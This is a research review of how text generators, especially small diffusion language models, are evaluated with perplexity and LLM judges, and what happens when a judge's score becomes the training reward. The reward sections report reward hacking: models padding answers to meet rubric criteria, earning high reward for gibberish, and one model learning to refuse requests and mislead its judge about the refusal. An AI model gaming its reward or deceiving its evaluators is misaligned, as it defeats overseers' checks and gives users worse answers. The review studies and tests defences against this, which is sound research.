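*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges' preference for their own answers extends to answers from related models. It used two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no model judged its own answers. On average, judges gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. The effect remained intact after controlling for measured quality, style and length.

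Answers from the judge's own family were also much more predictable to it, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but was still statistically significant. They treat this as an association, not proof of a cause.

Other studies also found that perplexity explains only part of judges' preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, where judges compared answers in different languages, the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Judges still preferred English when the perplexity difference was held constant. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of answers that were most predictable to each judge. If predictability fully explained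 self-preference, the self-preference ratio for these answers would be 1, meaning no bias. The ratio was close to 1 on health questions (1.03) but not on programming tasks (1.48).

Some researchers dispute how much of this self-preference is bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question. They compared each judge's votes for itself with its votes for another model in the same position. Only 51% of the examples from earlier studies remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference. Neither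 objection addresses the finding that judges also favour other models' predictable text. That finding matters more than self-preference for small diffusion models, because the judge hasn't written any of the texts.

Creative writing is a demanding test for an LLM judge, since good stories should sometimes be surprising. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five recent LLMs. Llama 3.3 70B scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, including fluency, novelty, surprise and overall creativity. Perplexity under the same model correlated negatively with all eleven scores, so less predictable stories tended to score lower, even on surprise. The correlation was moderate for originality and novelty and weak for surprise and creativity.

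The judge also gave AI-written stories higher scores on every dimension, while people's ratings differed significantly on only two. Some of the negative correlation between perplexity and the judge's scores may therefore come from the contrast between the two groups, if the AI stories were more predictable. Among the AI stories alone, the correlation was very weak and positive, though the judge's scores hardly varied. Among the human-written stories, it was again negative. Human readers' ratings also had weak negative correlations with perplexity, at −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration.

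### Where plain perplexity matches people better

Perplexity can agree with human ratings better than an LLM judge does. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared scores from a prompted model with the model's perplexity for the text, given the task. It used eight datasets with human ratings for 34 criteria. On criteria about the text itself, such as fluency, perplexity's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores.

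The table gives some of the individual correlations, with low perplexity counted as high quality. The basic prompt contained only a request to rate quality, while the full rubric defined the criterion and each score.

| What people rated | Perplexity | Basic prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Naturalness | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
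| Stories (HANNA dataset) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Use of the given facts (Llama 3 70B only) | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Perplexity did best on readability and fluency, and worst on qualities that require checking the content. This is relevant to small diffusion models because their unprompted texts contain little for a judge to check.

The result doesn't carry over directly to generators tuned for low perplexity. The datasets contain output from ordinary summarisers, chatbots and story generators, in which low perplexity is more likely to mean clean prose than repetitive text. In the steered models that Macocco and colleagues tested, where repetition was common, perplexity had no correlation with judged fluency. Murugadoss and colleagues also calculated perplexity with much newer models than GPT-2. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, had the highest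 overall correlation with people in their study (0.47), but they could not calculate perplexity with it for comparison.

### Position and length

Judges can also make errors unrelated to perplexity. In pairwise comparisons, the order of the texts can matter more than their content. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, 55.4% of verdicts changed to a different winner. For the Gemma judge, the figure was 78.8%.

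Random indecision can't produce such a high rate. If a judge chooses a given text with probability $p$ each time, regardless of its position, two independent verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. A higher rate means the judges were responding to position, and they did choose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders, as Franca and Tong did, cancels a constant preference for one position, but treating the reversed verdicts as ties also discards any real preference the judge had. Awuni and colleagues tested open models from 2024, so their rates may not apply to newer judges.

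Length is another source of error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines verbosity bias as a preference for longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM ratings of how wordy a text was correlated at 0.87 with its actual length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. This shows that LLM judges are strongly sensitive to length, but not that they prefer longer text. That preference varies between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four models but not in the fourth, Skywork.

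Diffusion benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by fixing the output length at 1,024 tokens. The problem can still arise when a judge reads only the first document in each output, as in the loopholing experiment, because documents vary in length.

### Rating scales and prompts

A judge may use so little of its scale that its scores can't distinguish the texts. In the creativity study, Llama 3.3 gave every AI-written story exactly 5 out of 5 on six of the eleven dimensions, including fluency and creativity. The stories came from five models, and people rated them on average 3.63 for fluency and 3.27 for creativity. GPT-4o's fluency scores for ELF-B, by contrast, were nearly all at the bottom of the scale.

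A finer scale helps only up to a point. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the news summaries on several scales, the average rank correlation with the experts' ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.339 for a scale from 1 to 5, 0.428 for 1 to 10 and 0.383 for 1 to 100. On the 100-point scale, most scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers such as 90.

When an LLM judge gives several scores in one reply, each score influences the next. GPT-4's scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.979 when it gave them together, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings. The sum of four or five such scores may therefore contain little more information than one score. Tutone and colleagues avoided this by asking about each dimension in a separate prompt, but their judge still gave the AI stories near-perfect scores.

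The wording of the prompt also affects how closely a judge agrees with people, though more detail doesn't always help. In the 2024 comparison by Murugadoss and colleagues, naming the criterion instead of asking about general quality raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people from 0.414 to 0.468. Adding a full rubric raised it only to 0.469. The same rubric raised Llama 3 8B's correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 but lowered Phi-3 Medium's from 0.367 to 0.334.

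An LLM judge can give different ratings in response to the same prompt. Stureborg and colleagues sampled GPT-4's ratings repeatedly and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. GPT-4's agreement with itself was 0.587, lower than the 0.659 between different human experts. Averaging repeated ratings reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every rating in the same direction.

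## What happens when the judge's score is the reward?

Training on an LLM judge's score can produce text that people prefer, but it can also produce text that the training judge rates increasingly highly while other judges rate it lower than before. Most of the evidence comes from autoregressive models that answer prompts and have 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it applies only partly to small diffusion models.

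### From a grade to a training signal

For open-ended tasks, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether a text meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the text earns. If $s_i$ is 1 when the text meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight, then

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

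A judge can also compare texts in pairs. When a model writes eight texts for one prompt, each text's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. A third option is a preference model, a network trained on many human choices between two texts to give any text a single score.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of texts for the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each text's reward. Training then makes the texts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

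### Why training finds what the judge overlooks

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training raises the sum, so if bias is easier to raise than quality, the gains come from bias.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains how this happens with rubrics. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount to the score however hard it is to meet. A medical answer may get as many points for a reminder to drink water as for correctly deciding whether the patient needs urgent care. The model can already write the reminder reliably, so during training it can raise its reward more easily by adding reminders than by making better decisions.

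The incentive is present before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on such rewards. Its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0, even though the same LLM judge applied both sets. Its answers became four times as long. The trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

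The damage from using a judge's score as the reward depends on the subject. When two judges compared medical answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answer to the trained model's in 65.7% of pairs and the other did in 93.6%. For models trained on writing tasks, the same judges preferred the untrained model's text in at most 1.4% of pairs.

A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a judge that agreed with three leading LLMs on 92% of criteria. Those three LLMs preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but conciseness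 had fallen by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on whether they were correct or free of faults.

### A story writer trained on its own verdicts

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. They reasoned that recognising the better of two stories is easier than writing it. When the untrained model chose among several of its own stories, GPT-5.2 did prefer the chosen stories to single attempts.

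In a comparison run, training the model with a fixed rubric and absolute grades raised the reward almost to its maximum but did not consistently improve the win rate against the untrained model.

Their own method changes the reward in two ways. The judge compares every pair among eight stories, on one criterion at a time. Training also starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are thirteen. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

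Motwani and colleagues based the interval of 100 steps on a separate test. When they trained models on only one criterion, the score for that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point changes the reward before the model over-optimises for the old one.

| | Untrained | Fixed rubric | Rubric curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
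| Win rate against the untrained model (GPT-5.2 as judge) | | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Win rate on a second benchmark (Claude 4.5 Opus as judge) | | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Repetition score (lower is better) | 11.51 | 13.58 | 7.52 |
| Output entropy after training, relative to the start | | 0.73 | 0.93 |

Training on the fixed rubric therefore made stories more repetitive, and the new method made them less repetitive. Some stories from models trained directly on their own verification signal also contained stray symbols. In one story, a string of symbols appeared in place of the length of time a reporter had covered small-town oddities.

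Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the new method's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of cases. This is good evidence that training on a judge's score can produce improvements that people recognise. The annotators did not read stories from the fixed-rubric model, so the only evidence that the new method beats that model comes from LLM judges and the repetition score.

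Pairwise judging accounts for most of the improvement on stories. The win rate was 69.6% with pairwise rewards and all criteria used from the start, compared with 55.7% with absolute grades and criteria introduced gradually. This may be partly because the average win rate within a group is always one half, so the model can't raise its average reward by exploiting a fault that all its texts share.

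### Steering a diffusion model with a preference model

Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *TESS 2*, used a preference model to steer a diffusion model during generation, without changing its weights. TESS 2 is a converted version of Mistral 7B, an autoregressive model, and usually refines its whole answer over 100 steps. At each step, the program passes the current prediction to the preference model and calculates which small change would raise the reward fastest. It then moves the prediction in that direction:

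$$\text{new prediction} = \text{prediction} + \eta \times \text{gradient of the reward}$$

The weight $\eta$ controls the strength of the steering. At a weight of 0.25, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judges answers to instructions, rose by 3 points. The AlpacaEval judge is separate from the preference model that did the steering, so the gain is not just a higher score from that model. Somewhat larger weights still helped a little, but much larger ones produced nonsense, mostly dashes, that still earned a high reward. The preference model was trained on comparisons between real answers, so its training probably gave it no basis for rating a page of dashes.

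When Tae and colleagues increased the number of steps beyond 500, the text became more repetitive. The repetition improved perplexity but significantly lowered the AlpacaEval judge's score.

A more restricted form of steering leaves less room for such failures. In *Reward-Weighted Sampling*, Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2025) had a preference model rate a masked diffusion model's provisional text at every step. The sampler multiplies all the network's raw scores by one factor that depends on this rating. The factor can change which blanks the sampler fills next, but not which token is most likely at any of them. Across six preference models, the steered text won 55.8% to 60.9% of comparisons with the default sampler's text and lost 34.7% to 40.2%.

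### Why a judge that looks accurate can choose badly

A judge's scores can agree well with reference ratings overall, yet the judge can still be bad at picking the best of several answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, which many developers would consider acceptable. But choosing the answer with the highest grade achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

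An invented example with three prompts and two answers to each shows how both can be true.

| Prompt | True quality of A and B | Judge's grades for A and B | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9, 0.8 | 90, 90 | Tie |
| Medium | 0.6, 0.5 | 50, 60 | B (wrong) |
| Hard | 0.3, 0.2 | 30, 20 | A (right) |

Across all six answers, the correlation between grades and quality is 0.97, because the judge gives high grades on the easy prompt and low grades on the hard one. But the chosen answers have an average quality of 0.55 (counting the tie as a random pick), the same as random choice would give. Perfect choices would average 0.60. The grades show which prompts get good answers, but they don't help choose between two answers to the same prompt.

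The real data has the same structure. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference ratings, and the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 grades, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons.

Asking the judge which of two answers is better recovers much of the information lost by grading them separately. On 7,000 pairs, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% with separate grades to 61.2% with pairwise verdicts, and ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Both shares are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. With four candidates, pairwise judging did not always help.

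The study did not train any models, but the problem should carry over to training. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so it removes the differences between prompts that make a judge look accurate.

Motwani and colleagues derive how much a judge's choices can help. Suppose two texts differ in quality by $\Delta$, and the judge picks the better one with probability $q$. On average, its choice then beats a random one by

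$$\Delta \left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If two texts differ in quality by 0.1 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain is 0.02. A small, idealised training step on pairwise wins provably improves quality in proportion to the average of this gain over all pairs. The gain falls to zero if the model's texts become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. It turns negative if training leads the model to produce texts that the judge overrates. A judge that is accurate on ordinary text may therefore be less accurate on the texts the model produces later in training.

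Experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) support this. The researchers trained small judges to imitate a large one, gpt-oss-120b, then used the small judges to train other models. A 14-billion-parameter judge that graded immediately agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more (0.88) than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first did (0.86). But models trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge earned top rewards from it while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Models trained with the reasoning judge scored highly with both that judge and gpt-oss-120b, but their outputs showed that they did not get those scores for a good reason.

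### Perplexity and a judge as rival targets

The most direct comparison would be to optimise two copies of the same generator, one for generative perplexity and the other for a judge's score, then measure both scores for each copy and ask people which copy's text they prefer. A search found no such experiment.

In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for creative writing with a reward based on perplexity and, for comparison, with a rubric reward. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model. LLM judges scored the results on four sets of writing tasks.

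| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Rubric reward | Perplexity-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelloBench, text completion | 38.70 | 32.52 | 38.91 |
| HelloBench, guided writing | 41.96 | 45.06 | 49.79 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 71.92 | 71.47 | 72.89 |
| WritingBench | 76.63 | 76.40 | 78.19 |

The perplexity-based reward gave better scores on all four, while the rubric reward left three of them below the starting point. However, this reward differs from generative perplexity because it measures how probable a reference answer becomes given the model's own reasoning and answer. The easiest way to exploit generative perplexity is to repeat phrases in a loop, since repeated text is predictable, but that doesn't make a well-written reference answer more probable. The reference answers may also have given this run information that the rubric lacked. Jiang and colleagues report neither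 generative perplexity nor human preferences between the two models.

Another experiment with a probability-based reward had the opposite outcome. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to summarise information about users. The model rewarded for log-probability learned to exploit that reward, and an LLM judge rated its summaries less accurate and less concise than those of models trained with other rewards. How a reward is designed may therefore matter more than whether it comes from probabilities or a judge.

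In the story experiment, human readers confirmed a gain from using a judge's score as the reward. None of the perplexity searches included human ratings, so we don't know whether people would have liked their output. The separate studies suggest that optimising for either score can increase repetition, in the judge's case because a fixed rubric may not penalise it. They also suggest that excessive length is more of a risk with rubrics, because a longer answer can meet more criteria, whereas perplexity is a per-token average.

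### How well the defences work

A judge kept out of training can show when the gains stop being real. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model on a separate benchmark every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by 22 points from its peak. They used Claude only for periodic checks because it costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

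Mahmoud and colleagues used their three-model panel in the same way, counting how often all three members disagreed with the training judge about criteria it had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrongly credited medical criteria rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A better training judge therefore protects against this error, although it can't make up for gaps in the rubric.

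They also found a warning sign that requires no second judge. This measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to the same texts with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. Within each training run, the measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 or higher, and both peaked at about the same time.

Liu and colleagues found a case in which held-out judges were fooled too. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the reasoning judge, learned to refuse requests and add text that misled the judge about the refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave these outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote the judging prompt to prevent this. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, preferred the model's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. The researchers found the problem by reading the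 outputs.

Using several judges as the reward might make it harder to exploit the faults of any one of them. Human raters preferred translations selected with several metrics, but a search found no experiment that averaged several LLM judges in training and measured the effect. Yang and colleagues tested a related method that takes less compute, which keeps one judge but ignores a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step. Late in training, this raised the held-out judge's score by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. The science score still declined during training, but by 16.4 points at best instead of 21.5. When Motwani and colleagues dropped criteria in their story experiment, the fixed rubric's win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7%.

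A penalty for drifting from the base model has worked less well. Adding one to the rubric curriculum cut its win rate from 73.9% to 50.5%, which is no better than the untrained model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored the lost quality only once the model had stopped learning. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty did not prevent over-optimisation against judges that grade without reasoning. These results fit the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that a penalty works much like stopping training early.

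Changing how the rubric combines its criteria into a score has a clearer benefit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the text meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria that the model meets independently. If it meets two of them 10% and 50% of the time, becoming more reliable on an easy third criterion raises the expected reward by only 0.15 times as much as under a plain sum. If it meets each of the other two 90% of the time, the same improvement raises the expected reward by about 2.4 times as much as under a plain sum. The reward therefore favours completing a group that the model already nearly satisfies over meeting isolated easy criteria.

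The full method also adds a condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. For Qwen3-4B, it raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the score on the ordinary rubrics from 32.1 to 35.0. The untrained model scored higher on the physicians' criteria, at 54.1, and a model fine-tuned on example answers, without a reward, scored higher still.

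## Does perplexity measured on human-written text track quality better?

Held-out perplexity, which is measured on human-written text, is much harder than generative perplexity to lower by writing repetitively. In one set of comparisons between samplers, held-out perplexity agreed with an LLM judge every time the judge had a clear preference. But a change to the sampler can make a model worse at predicting human text and still improve the text it generates.

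### Why collapse raises held-out perplexity

In a held-out test the text is fixed, so a generator can't improve its score by writing something easier to predict. A model that shifts probability towards a few texts has less left for all the others, including those in the test.

In the earlier example, human writers produce three texts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A generator that produces them with probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 has a better generative perplexity than a perfect copy, but its held-out perplexity is worse, at 3.27 compared with 2.83. If the generator never produced the third text, its held-out perplexity would be infinite.

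Held-out perplexity has the opposite weakness. It penalises a generator heavily for missing human text, but hardly at all for adding bad text. Suppose a generator writes excellent text 1% of the time and gibberish the other 99%. It still gives every human text at least a hundredth of the probability that a generator of only excellent text would. Its loss is therefore higher by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats per text. Over 1,024 tokens, that raises perplexity by less than 0.5%. Lucas Theis, Aäron van den Oord and Matthias Bethge (2015) made this argument about image generators in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*. Trained models don't divide so cleanly between excellent text and gibberish, but a low held-out perplexity doesn't guarantee that most of a generator's texts are good.

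### An exact score for each sampler

The usual held-out score for a masked diffusion model is no help in choosing a sampler. It is an upper bound on perplexity, calculated as if the sampler filled the blanks in random order, so every sampler for the same weights gets the same number. DUEL, the replay method of Turok and colleagues, gives each sampler its own exact score, provided it chooses positions by a deterministic rule and so has only one order for any given text. It works as follows:

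1. Take a human-written text and hide all its tokens.
2. Run the network to get a distribution over tokens for every blank.
3. Apply the sampler's rule to choose which blanks to fill.
4. Look up the probability of the true token at each chosen position, and add its logarithm to a running total.
5. Fill in the true tokens, and go back to step 2 until no blanks remain.

Generation follows the same loop, except that the sampler draws tokens instead of copying the true ones.

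Suppose the text is "the cat slept" and the rule always fills the blank where the network is most confident. It fills the first position first, where the network gives "the" a probability of 0.5. It fills the last position next. The network's top prediction there is "sat", and it gives the true word, "slept", only 0.1. Finally, it fills the middle position, where the network gives "cat" 0.25. The probability of the text is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.0125, about 4.3.

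The calculation runs the network as many times as generation does. Scoring a 1,024-token text with MDLM took 11.2 seconds, while a rough estimate of the usual bound took less than a hundredth of a second. DUEL is therefore practical for a final evaluation but not for monitoring training.

The table gives exact held-out perplexities for BD3-LM, a diffusion model with 110 million parameters that generates text in blocks of 16 tokens. The usual bound is 23.52 for every entry.

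| Rule for choosing positions | 1 token per step | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 21.46 | 44.51 | 109.00 | 240.27 |
| Most confident position first | 22.04 | 34.74 | 67.15 | 165.48 |
| Largest lead over the second-choice token | 22.35 | 32.33 | 57.66 | 141.31 |

Perplexity rises steeply when the sampler fills in several tokens per step, because it draws them independently. Left to right is the best order when filling in one token per step, but the worst when filling in several, probably because it fills in neighbouring tokens together and these depend on each other most.

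### Agreement with an LLM judge

To test whether these scores track quality, Turok and colleagues compared each pair of the three rules at each of the four speeds. They did this for BD3-LM, writing without a prompt, and for LLaDA-8B, continuing the first 32 tokens of a web text, which made 24 comparisons in total. In each one, Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 500 pairs of texts in both orders, without being told which sampler had produced which text. Turok and colleagues counted a preference as clear if the 95% interval around the win rate excluded one half.

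The table shows how often each score favoured the same sampler as the judge. MAUVE is a distributional metric.

| Comparisons | DUEL | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD3-LM, clear preference (7) | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| LLaDA-8B, clear preference (7) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All with a clear preference (14) | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| No clear preference (10) | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Generative perplexity failed only on the small model, where the left-to-right rule produced very repetitive text whenever it filled in more than one token per step. The unigram entropy of this text was 4.0 to 4.6 nats, compared with about 4.9 for the other rules. At all three of these speeds, the left-to-right rule had the best generative perplexity but was ranked worst by the judge. One of its texts ends with "I" repeated 264 times and has a perplexity of 4.76. A garbled but recognisable news story about a helicopter in Poland,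 generated with another rule, has a perplexity of 336.

Generative perplexity can also be misleading for reasons other than repetition. One LLaDA text starts as a fluent article about volcanoes and ends in gibberish, yet its perplexity is only 9.8 because the fluent opening dominates the average. The judge preferred a rambling but coherent story with a perplexity of 34.1.

The score of 14 out of 14 is weaker evidence than it seems, because in 12 of the 14 comparisons the left-to-right rule lost to one of the other two. The result therefore mostly repeats, across two models and three speeds, the finding that filling in neighbouring tokens together produces bad text. With one token per step, the judge had no clear preference in any of the six comparisons.

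The judge and DUEL also assessed slightly different samplers. Turok and colleagues generated the texts with nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each position, but DUEL leaves this step out. If the score included it, the perplexity would be infinite whenever a single word of the human-written text was among the discarded tokens. No people rated the texts, so the study shows only agreement with one LLM judge.

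### When worse predictions produce better text

Amin and colleagues found that sharpening worsened a model's predictions of human text in all 15 cases they tested. They hid one token in a human-written text and revealed each of the others with a probability that matched a stage of generation. They then recorded the probability the network gave the hidden token. The test used 512 texts, three versions of MDLM and five step counts from 2 to 1,024.

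Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 raised the average loss by 0.036 to 0.068 nats per token, which corresponds to a 4% to 7% increase in perplexity. All 15 intervals for the increase in loss exclude zero. The best temperature tested for prediction was always 1 or 1.05. In the same 15 cases, generative perplexity fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

The evidence that the generated text improved is narrower. The LLM judges that preferred sharpened text evaluated output from only the public version, one of the three. That version's sampler also used 32-bit random numbers, and the prediction test didn't include their effect.

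Longer training produced a similar mismatch. Amin and colleagues compared a version of MDLM trained for 915,000 steps with one trained for 20,800. The longer training lowered the prediction loss by 0.43 to 0.62 nats per token. But with the standard sampler and only 2 to 8 generation steps, the longer-trained version had worse generative perplexity, 1.4 times as high at 4 steps. The reversal shrank with moderate sharpening and disappeared at a temperature of 0.8. With 64 or more steps, the longer-trained version was better with every sampler. No judge scored these texts, and text generated in so few steps is very poor, so the reversal may reflect how generative perplexity behaves more than it reflects quality.

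### The two-token example in numbers

In the earlier example, two tokens should match 70% of the time, but the sampler draws them together in half of all cases. That example shows how worse predictions can lead to better output, and the table gives the size of the errors.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate when drawn together | 50% | 50% |
| Match rate when drawn one after the other | 70% | 90% |
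| Overall match rate | 60% | 70% |
| Average prediction error (nats) | 0 | 0.077 |
| Divergence of generated pairs from true pairs (nats) | 0.022 | 0 |

At 0.39, the network's overconfidence about the second token exactly makes up for the pairs drawn together.

If the true match rate is $s$ and the sampler draws the tokens together in a share $c$ of cases, the match rate it needs in the remaining cases is

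$$u = \frac{s - c/2}{1 - c}$$

With $s = 0.7$ and two equal steps, $c$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 0.9. With ten equal steps, $c$ is 0.1 and $u$ is 0.72, so the sampler needs far less sharpening. If $c$ is 0.6 or more, no temperature above zero can fully correct the output.

Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For a sampler that picks positions at random and can fill in several tokens at once, the divergence between the true distribution $P$ and the generator $G$ is

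$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, G) = B + C - R$$

$B$ is the penalty for drawing tokens together, which depends on the text and the number of steps. $C$ is the network's prediction error. $R$ corrects for the sampler being able to reach the same text by several routes. The probability of a text is an average over those routes, and $R$ is the amount by which the logarithm of that average exceeds the average of the logarithms.

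In the two-token example, $B$ is 0.041 nats at both temperatures. Sharpening raises $C$ from 0 to 0.077, but it raises $R$ by more, from 0.020 to 0.118, so the total $B + C - R$ falls to zero. The prediction test measures only $B + C$, so it captures the harm from sharpening but not the benefit.

Amin and colleagues also prove that a temperature of 1 is almost never optimal for this kind of sampler, even with perfect predictions. Sharpening with a temperature below 1 helped in 279 of 280 randomly generated distributions over two or three tokens. The benefit was typically small, with a median reduction in divergence of 5.6% at the best temperature. We can't infer from these toy cases how large the benefit is for real language.

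### Which distribution each score measures

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Amin and colleagues tested how well the network predicts a single hidden token. DUEL calculates the probability that the network and sampler together would write a given human text. In the two-token example, sharpening worsens the single-token predictions but improves the probability of the whole text, if that probability takes every route into account.

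DUEL can't show whether sharpening brings MDLM's whole output closer to human text, because MDLM's sampler picks positions at random, which leaves far too many routes to add up. Turok and colleagues varied only the rule for choosing positions, so the agreement they found between the score and the judge doesn't show how the score would respond to a change in temperature.

There is reason to expect some disagreement between held-out perplexity and a judge. With a deterministic rule, each text has only one route, so $R$ is zero and the benefit in the two-token example disappears. For a network with perfect predictions, sharpening could then only worsen the exact held-out score. A judge might still rate the sharpened text higher, because it scores only what the generator writes and doesn't account for rare words or unusual texts becoming less likely. Held-out perplexity includes those losses,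 so it is a good measure of how well a generator covers human writing, which is different from how good its typical text is.

### Comparing different kinds of model

Held-out perplexity is less reliable for comparing models that generate text in different ways. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They found that perplexity is informative within one family of diffusion models but can mislead across families. Their uniform-state model, which starts from random tokens instead of blanks, had worse held-out perplexity than the autoregressive and masked diffusion models but outperformed both on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

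Speed is another reason for the mismatch. Held-out perplexity doesn't measure it, so a model with worse perplexity can be the better choice if it generates text of the same quality faster. The GSM8K result is about solving problems, so it doesn't show that the uniform-state model writes better prose.

In an earlier comparison, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), masked models with 1 billion parameters beat uniform ones by a wide margin on every metric tested. The researchers adapted the uniform model's training objective to resemble the masked model's, which may have affected the result.

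Some of the differences between families also come from using a bound for diffusion models. With the bound, Turok and colleagues estimated that masked diffusion models need about 16 times as much training computation as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. With the exact calculation, the estimate for the same models and texts fell to about 9 times.

### Fine-tuned chatbots

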